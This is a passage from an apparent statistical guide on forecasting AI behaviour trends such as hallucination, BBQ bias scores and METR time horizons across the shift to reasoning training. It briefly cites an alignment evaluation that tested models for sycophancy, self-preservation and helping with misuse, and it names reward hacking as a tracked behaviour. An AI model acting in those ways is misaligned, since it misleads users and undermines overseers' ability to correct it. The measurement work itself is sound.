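The gap between the two lines is much larger on prompts resembling real ChatGPT use, with browsing on, than on SimpleQA. On these prompts, the share of claims containing an error fell by 26% in the non-reasoning line and 65% in the reasoning line, compared with relative falls of 10% and 13% on SimpleQA. If the reasoning line had improved only as much as the non-reasoning line, its error rate would have been 74% of o3's instead of 35%. The share of responses with a major error fell by 44% in the non-reasoning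 line and 78% in the reasoning line.

Something specific to the reasoning line probably contributed here. OpenAI says it focused especially on hallucinations that occur when its models reason about complex, open-ended questions, and ChatGPT conversations contain more such questions than SimpleQA does. The other likely reason is that o3 did unusually badly on long answers, as the hallucination case showed, so the reasoning line had more to gain. Studies of job training have the same problem, because people often enroll after an unusually bad year and their earnings would have recovered somewhat without the course.

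### Why gpt-5-main is an imperfect control

A control group shouldn't receive any of the treatment, but gpt-5-main may have received some, through heavier RL of other kinds or training on text written by reasoning models. If it learned from either, subtracting its improvement also removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

SimpleQA also skews the comparison between the two lines, because its creators mostly chose questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. A successor to GPT-4o would get some of these right even if it were no more reliable in general, so the benchmark exaggerates the improvement in the non-reasoning line.

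The parallel-trends assumption looks doubtful on other behaviors, because the reasoning and non-reasoning lines don't always move together. In OpenAI's harder test for disallowed content, gpt-5-thinking generally did as well as o3 or better. But gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although reviewers judged the sexual content low in severity.

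The estimate also depends on which published values an analyst uses for the old models. The next table repeats the SimpleQA calculation with the values OpenAI first published for GPT-4o and o3.

| | GPT-4o at 0.52 (August 2025) | GPT-4o at 0.61 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 at 0.46 (August 2025) | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| o3 at 0.51 (April 2025) | −0.06 | +0.03 |

A negative number means that the reasoning line improved more. The four estimates differ on which line did better, and two are well outside the interval of −0.04 to +0.02. The −0.01 estimate is the best choice because all its values come from one card. Still, differences between versions of the same model can matter more here than sampling error, and the usual interval does not account for them.

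The hallucination rate fell by 0.49 from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is hard to attribute to whatever lowered gpt-5-main's rate by 0.05. But the small models have no control. OpenAI's table has no result for gpt-5-main-mini, so we can't tell whether small non-reasoning models improved as much.

### Developers that adopted reasoning at different dates

Comparing developers at a single point in time can't show what adopting reasoning RL changed. In the joint evaluation, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests. On questions about people, o3 and o4-mini declined almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers to these questions, but also hallucinated more. All four are reasoning models, so the gap must come from something else the companies do differently.

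*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested models for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI took the combined results as a sign that reasoning models tend to behave better. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of a matched pair.

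A better comparison uses the different dates on which developers adopted reasoning training. OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months before Anthropic did, so Anthropic can serve as the control for that period. A single tester would need to run the same test on GPT-4o and o1, and on the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the rate of made-up answers fell by 8 percentage points from GPT-4o to o1 and by 5 points between the two Claude versions, the estimated effect of adoption would be a 3-point reduction.

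OpenAI's models would be a bad control for Anthropic's adoption of reasoning RL in February 2025 because their behavior was still changing after OpenAI's own adoption. On PersonQA, the hallucination rate rose by 13 points from o1 to o3. If Claude's rate had stayed the same over those months, the formula would wrongly show that Anthropic's adoption lowered it by 13 points. Only developers that haven't yet adopted reasoning RL are safe controls, and few large ones were left by the spring of 2025.

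The number of developers also limits what such a study can prove. Models from one developer share staff, data and methods, so each developer is closer to one observation than to several. Suppose only one of five developers adopts reasoning RL, and its models then change the most. If adoption had no effect and each developer was equally likely to show the largest change, the adopter would still show it one time in five.

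## Choosing what to fit and how far to forecast

Forecasters often have to give a number before anyone knows what caused a break, so they have to decide how much they can still learn about the new models from older models' results. Those results may be a good guide to a behavior's level, its rate of change, both or neither.

### Six options

| Option | Data needed | Assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
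| One pooled line | At least five comparable models | The trend didn't change | If it did change, the forecast gets worse with each release |
| One line plus a pulse | The same, and at least one release after the odd one | The deviation is over | Dismissing a lasting change as temporary |
| Level shift with a common slope | Two or three models on each side | The level changed but the rate of change didn't | Carrying an outdated slope forward |
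| Separate lines | At least three models on each side, preferably five | Older models say nothing about newer ones | Mistaking noise in a few new points for a trend |
| Partial pooling | Several developers or behaviors, measured the same way | Their changes resemble one another | Hiding a developer that really is different |
| No fitted trend | One recent value | The next value will be close to the last, within a wide range | Missing a steady drift |

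The choice can follow these steps:

1. Count the comparable models on each side of the break. If one side has none, or only a handful of runs with zero cases, don't fit a trend across it.
2. If only one or two reasoning models have results, fit a line to the older models and see how far the new ones fall from it. Then give one forecast for a lasting change and another for a temporary one.
3. With three or more models on each side, compare one line, a level shift and separate lines. If there are enough models to hold some back, judge each option by how well it predicts those. Prefer the simplest option unless another is clearly better.
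4. Add a pulse only if the next release went back to the old line.
5. If other developers' models took the same test, check whether partial pooling changes the forecast.
6. If two options do about equally well, report both forecasts.

Each extra coefficient makes a forecast less certain. The next table shows how much less certain for eight equally spaced models, four on each side of the break, with the 2-point scatter used in earlier examples. The numbers are standard errors in percentage points, and each applies only if that option's assumption is true.

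| Option | Slope | Trend at the next release | Trend four releases ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Level shift with a common slope | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Separate lines | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

In this example, separate lines forecast better on average than one line if the level jumped by more than about 5 points or the slope changed by more than about 1.3 points per release. A 6-point jump is therefore enough to justify splitting the series, but the Chow test would detect it only 23% of the time. An analyst who waits for a significant test result before splitting a short series will often keep one line for too long.

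### A drop that lasted one release

BBQ, the bias test from the hallucination case, shows the danger of deciding too early. On the test's ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is "unknown", GPT-4o scored 97% and o1-preview scored 63%. Even with only 100 questions, that gap would be more than six standard errors. An analyst who stopped there would have declared a break, but o1 scored 96% less than three months later.

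A line through the only two data points, GPT-4o and o1-preview, gives a forecast of 29% for the next release. Assuming a lasting drop gives 63%, and assuming a pulse gives 97%. A significance test can't distinguish between the last two assumptions, because it only shows that the models differed, not whether the difference will last.

The small models were better evidence. o1-mini scored 88% on the same questions and GPT-4o mini scored 89%, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model stop answering "unknown." OpenAI noted that o1-preview avoided that answer and o1 no longer did, but didn't explain why.

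Accuracy on the other half of BBQ, the questions with a clear answer, looks more like a level shift. It rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 94% for o1-preview and was 93% for o1. Averaging the two halves would mix a temporary drop with a gain that lasted at least one more release.

The choice of metric can reverse the direction of the pulse. When o1-preview gave an answer other than "unknown" to an ambiguous question, it avoided the stereotype 37% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4o and 5% for o1. By that measure, it was the least biased of the three. But it gave answers other than "unknown" so often that about 23% of all its answers to ambiguous questions were stereotyped, compared with about 3% for GPT-4o and 4% for o1.

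### A jump or a faster trend

The choice between a common slope and separate slopes matters most for long forecasts. A dispute about Anthropic's version of the ECI is an example, although the suspected break came long after the company's first reasoning model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate, that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

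dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the same graph with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview as well as a change in slope. The new slope was then only 1.63 times the old one. Leaving out the Mythos models gave a slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. Those two lines would soon cross, so dprkay expects one of them to bend.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers it valid to read the whole change as a jump with no acceleration when looking only at public models, but not once METR's data on unreleased models is included. Outsiders who track a model behavior over time rarely have such data.

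Before October 2025, the index was growing by about 15 points a year. If it only jumped, without a change in slope, the forecast for the next year is another 15 points. dprkay's Mythos line gives 27 to 29 points, and METR's trend gives about 29. The older slope is also uncertain. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

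### Borrowing from other developers

A developer with three reasoning models has a very uncertain slope of its own. Partial pooling moves that slope toward the average of other developers:

pooled slope = *w* × own slope + (1 − *w*) × average slope

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the developer's own slope, and τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across developers. Suppose a developer's hallucination rate rises by 2 points per release while the average across developers falls by 1. If *s* and τ are both 0.9, *w* is 0.5 and the pooled slope is +0.5. With more data, *s* shrinks and the developer's own results get more weight.

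The weak point is τ, which an analyst can't estimate well from data on three or four developers. It's best to try a small and a large value and see whether the forecast changes much.

Adding other developers can also change what the trend describes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when other companies' models are included. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. If so, 1.4 may better describe the industry, and 1.9 may better describe Anthropic.

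The same formula can pool several behaviors of one developer's models, once they are on a common scale such as log-odds. I would be much more careful with this kind of pooling, because even scores on the two halves of BBQ changed differently when o1-preview arrived, and hallucination and reward hacking have less in common than those two halves do.

### Replacing the indicator with the amount of RL

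In the break equation, *D* is 1 for every reasoning model, so o1-preview counts the same as a model with far more reasoning RL. An analyst who knew the amount *R* could use it instead:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *g* ln(1 + *R*)

*R* is the computation spent on reasoning RL, measured in a fixed unit, and is zero for older models. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of *R* has about the same effect once *R* is large. This version could represent an effect that builds up over several releases, which a single jump can't.

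For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows *R*. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, and Infobae reports that it saw the company's training and computing data, but METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public learned that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but not how much RL each model received.

Even with disclosure, the effects of *R* and *t* would be hard to separate if developers used more RL with each release, because the two would rise together. The amount of RL also doesn't show what the training rewarded, which determined whether models guessed or abstained in the controlled experiments. For now, this option is mainly useful for open models with published training details.

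### The case for and against one long series

METR's time horizons are a good test of whether to pool, because the series goes back to 2019. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, and the estimate depends heavily on where the series starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 5-hour horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
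| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |
| Later estimates | About 4 months | 8 times | 40 hours |

The later estimates come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which used METR's 80% horizon, and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

One reason to fit a single trend to the whole series is that AI developers have changed their methods before. Since 2019 they have moved from pretraining alone to RLHF and then to reasoning RL, so the long trend may already average over several such changes. METR found that growth during 2025 was consistent with the historical trend. Splitting the series also discards data. A slope fitted to the last four of eight equally spaced models has almost three times the standard error of a slope fitted to all eight.

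The argument against including older models in the fit is that developers trained them mainly for human approval, so their trend may be little help in forecasting models trained to pass automatic checks. Starting from GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and doubling it every 196 days gives about 1.9 hours for November 2025. METR measured 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly three times as much.

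That miss comes partly from the change of test. On METR's older tasks, the same calculation gives 2.9 hours and the measured value was 4.8 hours, so the forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.6.

The scale itself may account for some of the speedup. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length barely affects how hard they are for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

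Leading models crossed that easy stretch at about the time reasoning models arrived. The horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 80 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 110 days. Two pairs of models are weak evidence, but they suggest the 89-day figure is a poor basis for a long forecast.

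Newer work supports the estimated doubling times more than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of starting year has a much larger effect than either, cutting the doubling time by more than half.

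Measurements of new models may not soon show whether the 196-day or the 89-day doubling time fits better. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours. The 196-day trend implies a horizon of about 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 89-day trend implies about 9. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

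For time horizons, a doubling time of about four months is a sensible central forecast, with the 196-day and 89-day trends as slow and fast alternatives. Pooling data across training methods is easier to defend here than for most behaviors, because developers have tried to make models more capable under every method but work on hallucination or reward hacking only some of the time.

### Forecast intervals that allow for another break

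In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that by March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, or one about every 130 days over roughly 13 months. She therefore gave only about a 20% chance to anything faster, although the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days even on METR's older tasks. Her range should also have allowed more for measurement error, because the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate alone would produce a range about as wide.

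An ordinary forecast interval covers the scatter around the trend line and the uncertainty in its coefficients, but it is valid only if the trend continues. To allow for further breaks, a forecaster can simulate several thousand futures in which each release has some chance of a break, with its size drawn from a plausible range.

The table shows the result if each release has a 25% chance of a lasting jump, up or down, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The scatter is again 2 points, and the current trend is treated as known.

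| Releases ahead | 80% interval, no breaks | 80% interval, with breaks | 95% interval, no breaks | 95% interval, with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.6 | ±4.4 | ±3.9 | ±15.6 |
| 4 | ±2.6 | ±15 | ±3.9 | ±26 |

For the next release, the 80% interval less than doubles in width, but the 95% interval becomes four times as wide. Most releases will be ordinary and a few will fall far from the forecast, so widening both intervals by the same factor would make the 80% interval too wide or the 95% interval too narrow.

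The chance of a break is partly a judgment. A simple starting point is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of breaks in the last *n* releases. One break in six releases gives the 25% used here.

Developers' fixes need to be treated separately because they mostly reduce unwanted behavior and are more likely after a high rate is widely reported. After o3, the PersonQA forecast for the next release was 9% if the rise was a pulse and 28% if it was a lasting jump. A forecaster who thought a fix was 60% likely could take a weighted average of about 17%, but neither scenario leads to that rate. Reporting both values with their probabilities is more useful.

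A developer is more likely to fix a behavior if it measures the behavior, has acknowledged it publicly and can reduce it without losing much capability. The fix may work better on the developer's own test than on other tests, so the forecast should specify the test.

A forecast should stop when it no longer helps the decision. Suppose a company would add a safeguard if a rate of 20% were likely to persist. An interval of 16% to 24% for the next release may be useful. An interval of 5% to 35% for four releases ahead is compatible with either choice, so the company would do better to plan another measurement.

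### Judging a published trend

- **Which models are missing?** METR says its published horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models. In its list from mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no values.
- **Does the result survive other reasonable choices?** Lorica reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. A single published fit can hide a range like that.
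- **What does the interval cover?** METR's intervals for doubling times come from redrawing tasks and runs. They don't cover the choice of starting year or the chance of another break.
- **Are the units equal?** Capability measures may not have equal units, as Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues. For behavior rates, check whether the trend looks the same in percentage points and in log-odds.
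- **Can the test measure the predicted value?** Of METR's 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, only 5 have measured human times. The others rely on estimates.
- **Does the test resemble real use?** Naam estimates that AI agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still shows rapid improvement, with success on two-to-four-hour tasks rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. A benchmark can therefore get the direction right and the level badly wrong.
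- **What would prove the forecast wrong?** A useful forecast names the test, the model version, the date and a range, so that anyone can score it later.
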